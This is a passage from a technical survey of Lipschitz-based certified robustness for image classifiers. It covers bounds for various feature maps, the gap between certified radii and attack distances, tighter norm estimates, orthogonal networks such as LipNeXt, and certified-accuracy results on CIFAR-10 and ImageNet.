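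Raising $\lambda$ can reduce accuracy because the encoder may give the same code to inputs that previously had different codes. In the example, at $\lambda=0.2$, the input $(0.35,\,0.1,\,0)$ has the code $(0.15,\,0,\,0)$ and the classifier predicts class 1, while it predicts class 2 for $(0.1,\,0.35,\,0)$. At $\lambda=0.4$, both codes are zero, so both inputs get the same label and at least one prediction changes. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, every input of norm at most 1 has a code of zeros. Sulam and colleagues observed the same trade-off on MNIST, where $\lambda=0.3$ allowed larger certified radii than $\lambda=0.2$ but produced less detailed features.

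## Which other feature maps satisfy the conditions

A certificate for a linear classifier on learned features requires a Lipschitz constant for the feature map, either over the whole input space or near the given input. A stable inactive set can make the local constant smaller. ReLU networks and Lasso encoders can provide both a Lipschitz constant and a stable inactive set. Other feature maps often lack one of these, and some have a Lipschitz constant with no known useful bound.

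### Linear projections

A linear projection computes $\Phi(x)=Wx+b$, usually with fewer features than pixels. The whole classifier is then linear, so the exact radius survives. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead over class $j$ by $(a_c-a_j)\cdot W\delta$, and the distance to the decision boundary is

$$d(x)=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\|W^{\top}(a_c-a_j)\|_2}.$$

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives this formula and its $\ell_\infty$ version, which has the $\ell_1$ norm in the denominator. It compares two ways of choosing $W$. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the orthogonal unit-length directions along which the training data vary most. Sparse PCA also takes unit-length directions, but they need not be orthogonal. It limits the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero,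 so each direction depends on few pixels.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity shrinks the columns of $W$ and so enlarges the radius in both norms. This is true for $\ell_\infty$ but not for $\ell_2$. Both methods give every row of $W$ length 1, so sparsity moves weight between pixels without reducing the sum of squares. A single direction with equal weights on $k$ pixels has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 for every $k$, but an $\ell_1$ norm of $\sqrt k$. Using 49 pixels of a 28 × 28 image instead of all 784 cuts the $\ell_1$ norm from 28 to 7. For the same margin, the $\ell_\infty$ radius becomes four times as large and the $\ell_2$ radius stays the same.

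With several directions, PCA has operator norm 1, the smallest possible for a matrix with rows of length 1. Sparse directions that overlap can only raise the norm. For example, two such rows with inner product 0.5 have operator norm $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$. Overlap may still help for a particular pair of classes by reducing the denominator. If $a_c-a_j=(1,-1)$, the denominator is 1 for these two rows, compared with $\sqrt2$ for orthogonal rows.

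In their experiments, Steunou and colleagues put a small nonlinear network after the projection. On handwritten digits and a two-class task from CIFAR-10, the models with sparse PCA lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks. The exact formula does not cover these models, so the experiments provide little evidence about certified radii.

A linear feature stays at zero throughout a ball only if its row of $W$ and its bias are both zero. Projections therefore have no useful stable inactive set, but they don't need one.

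### Gaussian kernel features

Kernel methods score an input by its similarity to training examples. The Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It equals the inner product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$ for a feature map into an infinite-dimensional space. A program never has to compute the features themselves. Since $k(x,x)=1$, every feature vector has length 1, and

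$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2^2=2-2k(x,x')\ \le\ \frac{\|x-x'\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}$$

because $1-e^{-t}\le t$. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore $1/\sigma$. No smaller constant is valid, since the two sides become equal in the limit as $x'$ approaches $x$.

The norms of the head can also be computed from the kernel. If class $j$ has the score $\sum_i\alpha_{ji}k(x_i,x)$, then $\|a_c-a_j\|_2^2=\beta^{\top}K\beta$, where $\beta=\alpha_c-\alpha_j$ and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training examples.

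Suppose $\sigma=1$ and two classes have one example each, at 0 and 2 on the number line. The input $x=0$ has a lead of $1-e^{-2}\approx0.865$, and the norm of the head difference is 1.315. The certificate is $0.865/1.315\approx0.66$, and the true distance to the boundary is 1. A kernel with $\sigma=2$ raises the certificate to 0.89 without moving the boundary. However, wider kernels are not always better, because they make it harder to fit a finely detailed boundary.

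When the scores have no constant terms, the unit length of the features allows a larger radius. Let $D=\min_j g_j(x)/\|a_c-a_j\|_2$, the distance to the boundary in feature space. Any unit vector across the boundary has an inner product of at most $\sqrt{1-D^2}$ with $\Phi(x)$, so the label cannot change while $k(x,x+\delta)$ exceeds that value. This certifies every perturbation smaller than $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(1-D^2)}$, which is 0.75 in the example with $\sigma=1$.

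The Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere. Its features offer no stable inactive set, and the certificate has to rely on the Lipschitz constant alone.

### Nearest-prototype classifiers on learned features

A nearest-prototype classifier stores typical examples of each class and returns the class of the closest one. If distances are measured between feature vectors and class $j$ has one prototype with features $v_j$, then

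$$-\tfrac12\|\Phi(x)-v_j\|_2^2=v_j\cdot\Phi(x)-\tfrac12\|v_j\|_2^2-\tfrac12\|\Phi(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the classifier is a linear head with rows $v_j$ and a constant added to each score. The margin-over-Lipschitz theorem therefore applies.

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state the theorem for any classifier on top of an encoder with Lipschitz constant $L$. A certified radius of $\varepsilon$ in feature space gives a certified radius of $\varepsilon/L$ in input space. For prototypes they use $\varepsilon=\frac12(d_--d_+)$, where $d_+$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and $d_-$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

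The linear formula is at least as good. For a correct prototype $v_+$ and a wrong one $v_-$, it gives

$$\frac{d_-^2-d_+^2}{2\,\|v_+-v_-\|_2}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(d_--d_+),$$

since $d_-+d_+\ge\|v_+-v_-\|_2$ by the triangle inequality. With several wrong prototypes, one takes the minimum over all of them. For prototypes at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and features $(0,3)$, half the difference between the distances is only 0.30, while the boundary is 1 away.

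Finding a valid $L$ for the encoder is harder. Khan and colleagues pair each training image with a copy that has Gaussian noise added. They train a small convolutional network with a penalty that applies when the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the input. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit. Increasing the penalty's weight tenfold reduced the violations on CIFAR-10 to 40%, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

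Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they report as empirical. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, while every model without the penalty was close to zero. On CIFAR-10, another attack needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

A sample without violations would not certify the encoder either, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. For example, the map $\Phi(x)=w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2=1$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but on 784 pixels a random perturbation is nearly orthogonal to $w$ and moves the feature by only about 0.0285 times the perturbation's length on average. Khan and colleagues measured an average of 0.028 on MNIST, which is therefore compatible with a true constant about 30 times the target. That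 constant would make the valid radius 30 times smaller.

Prototypes do not add a stable inactive set. If the encoder has one, the features in that set can be left out of $v_+-v_-$, as with any other linear head.

### Convolution, pooling and residual connections

A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image. It is linear, and Luo and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the operator norm of the whole linear map, which can exceed the norm of the filter. For example, the filter $(1,-1)$ has norm $\sqrt2$, but it doubles the magnitude of the alternating signal $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$.

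The Fourier transform makes the norm easier to compute. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform splits the convolution into separate matrices, one per frequency, that act only on the channels. Brau and colleagues build convolutions with constant 1 by requiring each of these matrices to have operator norm at most 1. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it. A padded convolution is part of a wrapped convolution on a larger image, so the largest norm over all possible frequencies is still a valid bound.

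Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows has constant $1/2$. Max pooling over separate windows has constant 1, because the maximum of a window can change by no more than the largest change in any of its values. If the windows overlap and each value belongs to up to $m$ of them, the bound for max pooling rises to $\sqrt m$. For 3 × 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, $m=4$ and the bound is 2.

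A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which gives $x+\phi(x)$. The usual bound is 1 plus the constant of $\phi$, as Luo and colleagues show. Fifty blocks whose inner maps each have constant 0.1 then have a bound of $1.1^{50}\approx117$. The bound ignores any cancellation between $x$ and $\phi(x)$, and some designs exploit that cancellation. One layer that Brau and colleagues list is

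$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

The layer's constant is at most 1, because wherever the layer is differentiable, its Jacobian is symmetric and has all its eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1. Adding the constants of the two terms gives a looser bound of 3.

Muthukumar and Sulam state that convolutional networks can be shown to be sparse local Lipschitz but leave the details to future work. The formulas for a single ReLU layer also apply to a convolution followed by ReLU. Each feature is one filter applied at one position, and its distance from switching on is its pre-activation divided by the norm of the filter. One stored norm per filter is enough for all positions away from the image edge.

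Sharing filters makes it harder to lower the scale. A filter for vertical edges may be off across the sky in a photograph and on along a tree trunk. Deleting only the positions where it is off leaves a matrix that is no longer a convolution, so the Fourier method does not compute its norm. Power iteration still works if the program sets the deleted positions to zero at each step. The reduction may be small, though. With the filter $(1,-1)$, keeping only five adjacent positions gives a norm of 1.93, compared with 2 for the whole convolution. Keeping only isolated positions reduces it to $\sqrt2$. If a filter is off everywhere, the program can remove its channel, and the reduced layer is still a convolution.

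Pooling and residual connections also affect which features stay at zero. A max-pooled ReLU feature is zero only if every value in its window is zero. A residual connection adds $x$ to $\phi(x)$, which usually makes the zero features nonzero unless another ReLU follows the addition. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz constants of $1/4$ for the sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. All three activations therefore preserve a global Lipschitz constant, but none is zero over a whole interval, so they give no stable set of inactive features.

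### Self-attention

Transformers split their input into $n$ vectors called tokens, such as the patches of an image. A self-attention layer replaces each token by a weighted average of all the tokens, after multiplying them by a matrix. In the standard form, the weights come from inner products between tokens. With the tokens as rows of $x$ and three learned matrices, a single attention head computes

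$$\mathrm{Att}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_QW_K^{\top}x^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right)xW_V,$$

where $d_K$ is the length of the vectors being compared and the softmax turns each row of inner products into weights that add up to 1.

This function has no global Lipschitz constant. Take two tokens that are single numbers, $h$ and $R$, and set all the matrices and $d_K$ to 1. The layer replaces the first token by

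$$(1-w)\,h+wR,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{h^2-hR}} .$$

At $h=0$ the slope with respect to $h$ is $\frac12+\frac{R^2}4$. It is 25.5 for $R=10$ and 2,500.5 for $R=100$, so no finite constant bounds the slope for every input. The $R^2$ term arises because a small change in the first token shifts the weights at a rate proportional to $R$, and this shift multiplies a difference between tokens that is also proportional to $R$.

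If the tokens are bounded, a constant exists. Luo and colleagues report several bounds, including one by Castin and others for inputs in a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero:

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt{\left\|\frac{W_K^{\top}W_Q}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right\|_2^2\rho^4(4n+1)+n}\,.$$

If both matrix norms are 1 and the input has 197 tokens, a common number for an image, this factor is about 54 for $\rho=1$ and about 4,900 for $\rho=10$. Multiplying twelve factors of 54 gives more than $10^{20}$, so a layer-by-layer bound on a deep transformer is useless for certification.

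Pixel values are bounded, but later layers need separate bounds. Layer normalisation keeps tokens bounded by rescaling each one according to its variance. Brau and colleagues note that its gain diverges as the variance approaches zero. Programs usually add a small constant to the variance, and a constant of $10^{-5}$ caps the gain at about 316 before any learned scaling.

Other designs change the attention formula. One replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the two-token example, the weight of a distant token then shrinks exponentially in $R^2$, which more than offsets the factor of $R^2$ in the slope. The resulting Lipschitz constant is finite but grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, which Brau and colleagues describe, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the normalisation and the residual connections. Brau and colleagues know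 of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so attention does not create a stable inactive set. ReLU layers elsewhere in a transformer could have one, but it would not remove the attention layers' large constants.

### Encoders that keep the k largest activations

A top-$k$ encoder computes $z=Wx+b$, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. It has no global Lipschitz constant. If $k=1$ and two activations are tied at a value $v>0$, an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the features from $(v,0)$ to $(0,v)$, a jump of length $v\sqrt2$.

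Away from ties, the encoder has a positive local radius. Let $K$ be the set of kept features at $x$, and let $w_i$ be row $i$ of $W$. A perturbation changes the gap between a kept activation $z_i$ and a dropped activation $z_{i'}$ by $(w_i-w_{i'})\cdot\delta$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the same features remain in $K$ for every perturbation smaller than

$$\rho(x)=\min_{i\in K,\ i'\notin K}\frac{z_i-z_{i'}}{\|w_i-w_{i'}\|_2}.$$

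Within this distance, all $p-k$ dropped features stay at zero and the kept ones are linear in the input. The map is therefore sparse local Lipschitz with $s=p-k$ and local scale $\|W_K\|_2$, where $W_K$ contains the rows of the kept features. Because the map is exactly linear there, the certificate can also use the exact linear formula:

$$r(x)=\min\left\{\rho(x),\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\|W_K^{\top}(a_c-a_j)_K\|_2}\right\}.$$

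For example, let $W$ be the identity, $k=1$ and $x=(0.9,\,0.5,\,0.3)$, so the features are $(0.9,0,0)$. If the first two features are the scores of two classes, the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.9. The margin alone would allow a radius of 0.9, but the gap gives $\rho=0.4/\sqrt2\approx0.283$, which is also the true distance to the nearest label change. At $(0.7,\,0.7,\,0.3)$ the two activations tie, and the margin of class 1 jumps from 0.7 to $-0.7$. A large margin doesn't protect the label here because the label changes without the margin first shrinking to zero.

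A near-tie between features is worse for the certificate than a ReLU neuron that is almost on. The ReLU certificate can allow such a neuron to switch, since its feature grows continuously from zero. At $x=(0.501,\,0.5,\,0.3)$, a perturbation of only 0.0007 changes which feature the top-1 encoder keeps, and the feature vector then moves by about 0.71. Requiring fewer features to stay at zero would allow the change, but the local scale would have to be about 1,000. The small radius is also correct here, but it would be too pessimistic if both features added equally to the score of the same class, because the jump would then not affect the label.

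Encoders of this kind predate the certificate. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) put a sparsifying front end before a classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7. Without the front end, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 0% under an attack with full access to the model. With a front end that kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.6% without an attack and 94.6% under attack. The benefit shrank as the front end kept more coefficients. These results are not certificates because they only measure accuracy under particular attacks.

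### Frozen encoders with a new linear head

Many developers freeze a pretrained encoder's weights and train only a new linear head. The new head changes $A$ and the margins, but the encoder's Lipschitz constant, local radius and local scale stay the same.

This puts a ceiling on what a new head can achieve. If $x$ and $x'$ receive different labels, their distances to the decision boundary in feature space add up to at most $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2$. With a global constant $L$, the certificates therefore satisfy

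$$r(x)+r(x')\ \le\ \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2}{L}.$$

If the feature vectors are 20 apart and the best available bound on the encoder is $L=10^4$, the two certified radii add up to at most 0.002 for any linear head. Larger radii require a better bound.

The choice of head can still affect robustness below that ceiling. Khan and colleagues fitted several heads to the same frozen network. On MNIST without the Lipschitz penalty, their attack needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.91 for the ordinary linear head and 1.57 for the prototype head. With one prototype per class, both heads are linear in the features, so the difference must come from better-placed boundaries or a less effective attack on the prototype head. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations because the attack loss depended on the head.

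Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to protect pretrained classifiers without retraining them. Their program can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose the score vector has a valid Lipschitz constant $L$ and the attacker's budget is $\nu$. The original class led before the attack, so no other class can lead it by more than $\sqrt2L\nu$ afterwards. Rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\nu$ therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. This rule accepts exactly the inputs whose ordinary certified radius exceeds $\nu$, so a loose $L$ makes it reject too many clean inputs.

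Zhang and colleagues call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous. They replace $L$ with a local estimate from slightly perturbed copies of the input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is large enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. These percentages don't measure the share of clean images with a certified label.

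The share of clean inputs rejected depends strongly on the budget. At a budget of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 inputs. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, but it changes the encoder, which the method was meant to avoid. For a vision transformer at a budget of 0.1, the rejection rate was only 3.6%.

### Comparison of the feature maps

| Feature map | Global Lipschitz constant | Useful stable inactive set | What a program can compute |
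|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | $\lVert W\rVert_2$, which is 1 for PCA | none, and none needed | the exact distance to the boundary |
| Gaussian kernel | $1/\sigma$ | none | the constant and the norms of the head |
| Prototypes on learned features | that of the encoder | that of the encoder | the feature-space distance; an input radius only with a valid encoder bound |
| ReLU network | yes, at most the product of the layer norms | yes, neurons far from switching on | valid radii and scales; the smallest global constant is hard to find |
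| Convolutional ReLU network with pooling or residual connections | yes, from the norms of its parts | yes, but it may lower the norm only slightly | global bounds once; reduced norms separately for each input |
| Dot-product attention | none on unbounded inputs, finite on bounded ones | none | bounds that are usually too large for deep networks |
| Top-$k$ encoder | none | yes, all dropped features away from ties | the exact radius within which the kept set is constant, and the scale |
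| Lasso encoder | $1/\sigma_{\min}(D)$ if the atoms are linearly independent | yes, atoms far from entering the code | the encoder gap and a local scale for each input |
| Frozen pretrained encoder | depends on the architecture; a new head does not change it | depends on the activation functions | often only a very loose bound or an uncertified estimate |

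## How close certified radii come to the true distance

A certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. For the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained without regularisation, the three factors they measured multiply to about 82, so the smallest perturbation their attack found was about 82 times the certified radius. The true distance lies between these two values. A better algorithm can close part of such a gap, but closing the rest requires a different model.

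### Four sources of slack

Take a feature map with $K$ ReLU layers, and in each layer choose a set of neurons that stay off for every perturbation of norm at most $\rho$. Let $W^k_J$ be the weight matrix of layer $k$ without the rows of its own chosen neurons and without the columns for those of the layer before. These matrices define the reduced network $\Phi_J$, which agrees with $\Phi$ within the local radius $\rho$. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(\Phi_J)$ be its smallest Lipschitz constant, and let $G_j$ be the largest norm that the gradient of the lead over class $j$ reaches within the local radius. Then

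$$G_j\ \le\ \|(a_c-a_j)_J\|_2\,\mathrm{Lip}(\Phi_J)\ \le\ \|(a_c-a_j)_J\|_2\prod_{k=1}^K\|W^k_J\|_2\ \le\ 2\,\|A\|_2\prod_{k=1}^K\|W^k_J\|_2 .$$

Dividing the lead by the last expression gives the smallest radius, and each expression further to the left gives a larger one. All of these radii are valid up to the cap $\rho$. Even the radius from $G_j$ can be smaller than the true distance, because the lead may be steep only in a part of the ball that the shortest path to the boundary avoids.

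| Source of slack | What a better algorithm can do | What a different model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the head | remove it with the norms of $(a_c-a_j)_J$, at almost no cost | nothing more is needed |
| Product over layers | reduce it by bounding several layers together | make the product exact with layers that preserve length |
| Worst-case direction in the reduced network | bound the gradient of each lead, or split the ball into smaller pieces | give the lead the same slope everywhere |
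| Cap from the local radius | hold fewer features at zero | raise a ceiling such as $\lambda$ in a Lasso encoder |

Holding no feature at zero removes the cap for a ReLU network, but not for a Lasso encoder with more atoms than input dimensions.

No algorithm can certify a radius larger than the true distance, and ordinary training does little to increase that distance. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero only about 0.07 away, so even a perfect algorithm could certify no more than that. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a margin of only about 0.34 at the same image, but its certified radius is 0.24, more than three times the ResNet's true distance.

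### Certificates and attacks as a bracket

When an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size $u$, a certified radius of $r$ is too small by a factor of at most $u/r$. Bisection along the line from the input to the attacked point can lower $u$. If an attack succeeds at 0.9, the program tests the point at 0.45. If the label has changed there too, 0.45 becomes the new upper bound, and otherwise the program tries 0.675. The search covers only that line, so there may be a closer label change in another direction. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this search after DeepFool has crossed the boundary.

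Certificates and attacks also give lower and upper bounds on the share of a test set that is robust at a fixed radius. Murray examined a fully connected CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141. A global Lipschitz bound certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks changed the label of at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose, though a stronger attack might also have changed the label of some of these images.

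### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Complete verification would give the exact distance by bisection, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result Brau and colleagues credit to Katz and others (2017). A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a small construction shows that finding one can be as hard as solving a logical puzzle.

Take a formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses that must all hold, each with three different variables, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Deciding whether any assignment satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. Let each variable be a pixel between 0 and 1. For the clause above, the neuron

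$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big)$$

is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. The function $t(x_i)=x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let the score of class 1 be the sum of all the clause neurons plus $m\sum_i t(x_i)$, and let class 2 have the constant score $1/2$.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, class 1 scores 0 at the matching corner of the cube, so the network predicts class 2 there. Otherwise, class 1 scores at least 1 at every corner. Moving pixel $i$ away from its corner value by $t$ lowers the clause neurons by at most $mt$ in total, and the last term adds $mt$ back, so the network predicts class 1 throughout the cube. In either case, it predicts class 1 at the centre, where every pixel is $1/2$. The prediction at the centre is therefore robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $1/2$ exactly when the formula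 has no solution. Clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 with two more ReLUs extends the argument to the Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt n/2$, which reaches every corner.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the problem can be much easier for networks with large linear regions, like those that Croce and colleagues trained. For an ordinary network, however, the number of activation patterns that a search may have to check grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons.

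### Tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Even the product bound needs valid norms, and power iteration approaches them from below. Gram iteration approaches them from above. Starting from $M_0=W$, it computes $M_k=M_{k-1}^{\top}M_{k-1}$, which squares the operator norm at each step. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm, so

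$$\|W\|_2\ \le\ \|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the bounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006 for $k=0$, 1 and 2. The improvement matters in a deep network because the layers' overestimates multiply. On Murray's test networks, simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all the layers by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$.

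The product of exact norms can still be loose, and a semidefinite program reduces this slack by treating the layers together. For one hidden layer, compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The pre-activations differ by $\Delta z=W\Delta x$ and the features by some $\Delta v$. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so $\Delta v_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta v_i)\ge0$ for every neuron. With $b=a_c-a_j$, suppose there are multipliers $t_i\ge0$ for which

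$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-(b\cdot\Delta v)^2-2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta v_i)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all }\Delta x,\Delta v .$$

The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the lead changes by at most $L\|\Delta x\|_2$. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, so the condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A solver searches for the multipliers that allow the smallest $L$.

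For the three-neuron network, this gives $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$, compared with 7.75 from the separate norms and a true constant of 6.08. The value 7.07 is still too large because the program allows the first and third neurons to be active at the same time. With the third neuron deleted, the program gives $\sqrt2$, the exact rate near the input.

More accurate bounds take longer to compute. The matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every neuron, and the semidefinite bound for the three-layer digit network mentioned earlier took almost five minutes. ECLipsE, a 2024 method, breaks the problem into small steps, one layer at a time. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) lists run times of 12 to 96 seconds for ECLipsE on five networks with 3 to 20 layers of 100 or 200 neurons. It also reports that ECLipsE underestimated the Lipschitz constant on four of the tested networks,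 which a valid upper bound cannot do. A numerical or software problem seems the most likely explanation, but a certificate based on those values would still be unsafe.

Dölz and colleagues propose a faster estimate that uses only input and output data. It includes the largest ratio of output change to input change over pairs of data points, and it took at most 9 seconds on the same kind of network. For a one-layer linear network, it gave 1.11, while the exact Lipschitz constant was 1.12. Because the estimate approaches the constant from below, it is useful for diagnosis but not for certification.

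Bound propagation computes bounds that hold for a whole ball of inputs at once. Luo and colleagues list a version for derivatives among the main families of Lipschitz estimates. The simplest form of bound propagation computes an interval $[l,u]$ for each neuron's pre-activation $z$, layer by layer. If $u\le0$, the neuron is always off, and if $l\ge0$, ReLU acts as the identity. Otherwise, the neuron is undecided, and the line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ bounds its output from above. For the interval $[-1,1]$, this line allows an output of 0.5 at $z=0$, where ReLU gives 0. These errors accumulate with depth and with the number of undecided neurons, so the method works best at small radii. It is also slower than multiplying precomputed norms. In Murray's tests, a Lipschitz certifier on a laptop processor was more than ten times as fast as a bound-propagation program on a graphics processor.

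Any of these methods can also be used on the reduced network. Any Lipschitz constant of $\Phi_J$ is a valid local scale, and the smaller matrices speed up the solver. But these matrices depend on the input, so each input needs its own calculation. At five minutes per image, 10,000 test images would take about 35 days.

### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

One can also choose a model for which the product of the layer norms is an accurate bound. An orthogonal matrix, with $W^{\top}W=I$, preserves the length of every vector. If every layer is orthogonal, the product of the norms is 1, and no direction is stretched less than another. The activation functions between the layers must preserve lengths too, and ReLU does not. For example, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but each of its two weight matrices has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Many orthogonal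 networks therefore use the absolute value as the activation function, or sort the activations in pairs.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design up to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies the image's channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel, and applies the transposed matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes absolute values on some of the channels. The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrapped edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, which means that it only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign.

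An ordinary gradient step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). That exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. They approximate the exponential with a short polynomial and remove the accumulated error with a singular value decomposition after each pass over the data.

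A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for useful certificates, since a constant function also has it. Training must also enlarge the margins. A correctly classified image has a certified radius above $\varepsilon$ when its margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 for $\varepsilon=0.141$. One loss that Brau and colleagues describe is $\max\{0,\sqrt2\,\varepsilon-M\}$, where $M$ is the true class's score minus the highest other score. In an ordinary network, training could reduce this loss by multiplying the last layer by 10, without moving the decision boundary. If the Lipschitz constant is fixed, training has to move the boundary away from the image. This is the main reason such a network certifies more than one analysed only after training.

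### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues report for their own network and for BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network with layers built from reflections. All radii are Euclidean, and 0.141 and 0.424 are rounded from 36/255 and 108/255. "Generated images" means that the training data included additional images produced by a diffusion model.

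| Data set | Network | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 0.141 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 0.141 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 0.141 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
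| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from separate models, each trained for a different radius. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling its size added another 2.5 points. Without generated images, a larger model was not better at every radius. At radius 0.424, the 64-million-parameter version certified 45.9% and the 256-million-parameter version 43.3%. A design from 2022 reached 49.0% at that radius, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

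Accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the clean accuracy. For the best CIFAR-10 model at radius 0.141, it is therefore between 81.7% and 92.7%, so an exact certificate could add at most 11 points. At radius 0.424, the difference is almost 37 points. Murray's fully connected network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 36.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.141.

Murray's attack results are the only empirical figures here at the same radius as the certified ones. Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, reached by a model trained on 300 million generated images. They give no norm or radius for it, so it cannot be compared with the certified figures.

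Randomised smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier has 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 49% at the smaller radius of 0.141, where LipNeXt has 41.2%. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need only one evaluation of the network.

Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz constant. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns a given class under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\Psi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues point out that $\Psi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$. For top-two probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, this gives the radius

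$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

or 0.64 for $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. The constant depends only on the noise, so a deeper base network does not make it worse. I think this explains much of smoothing's advantage on large networks.

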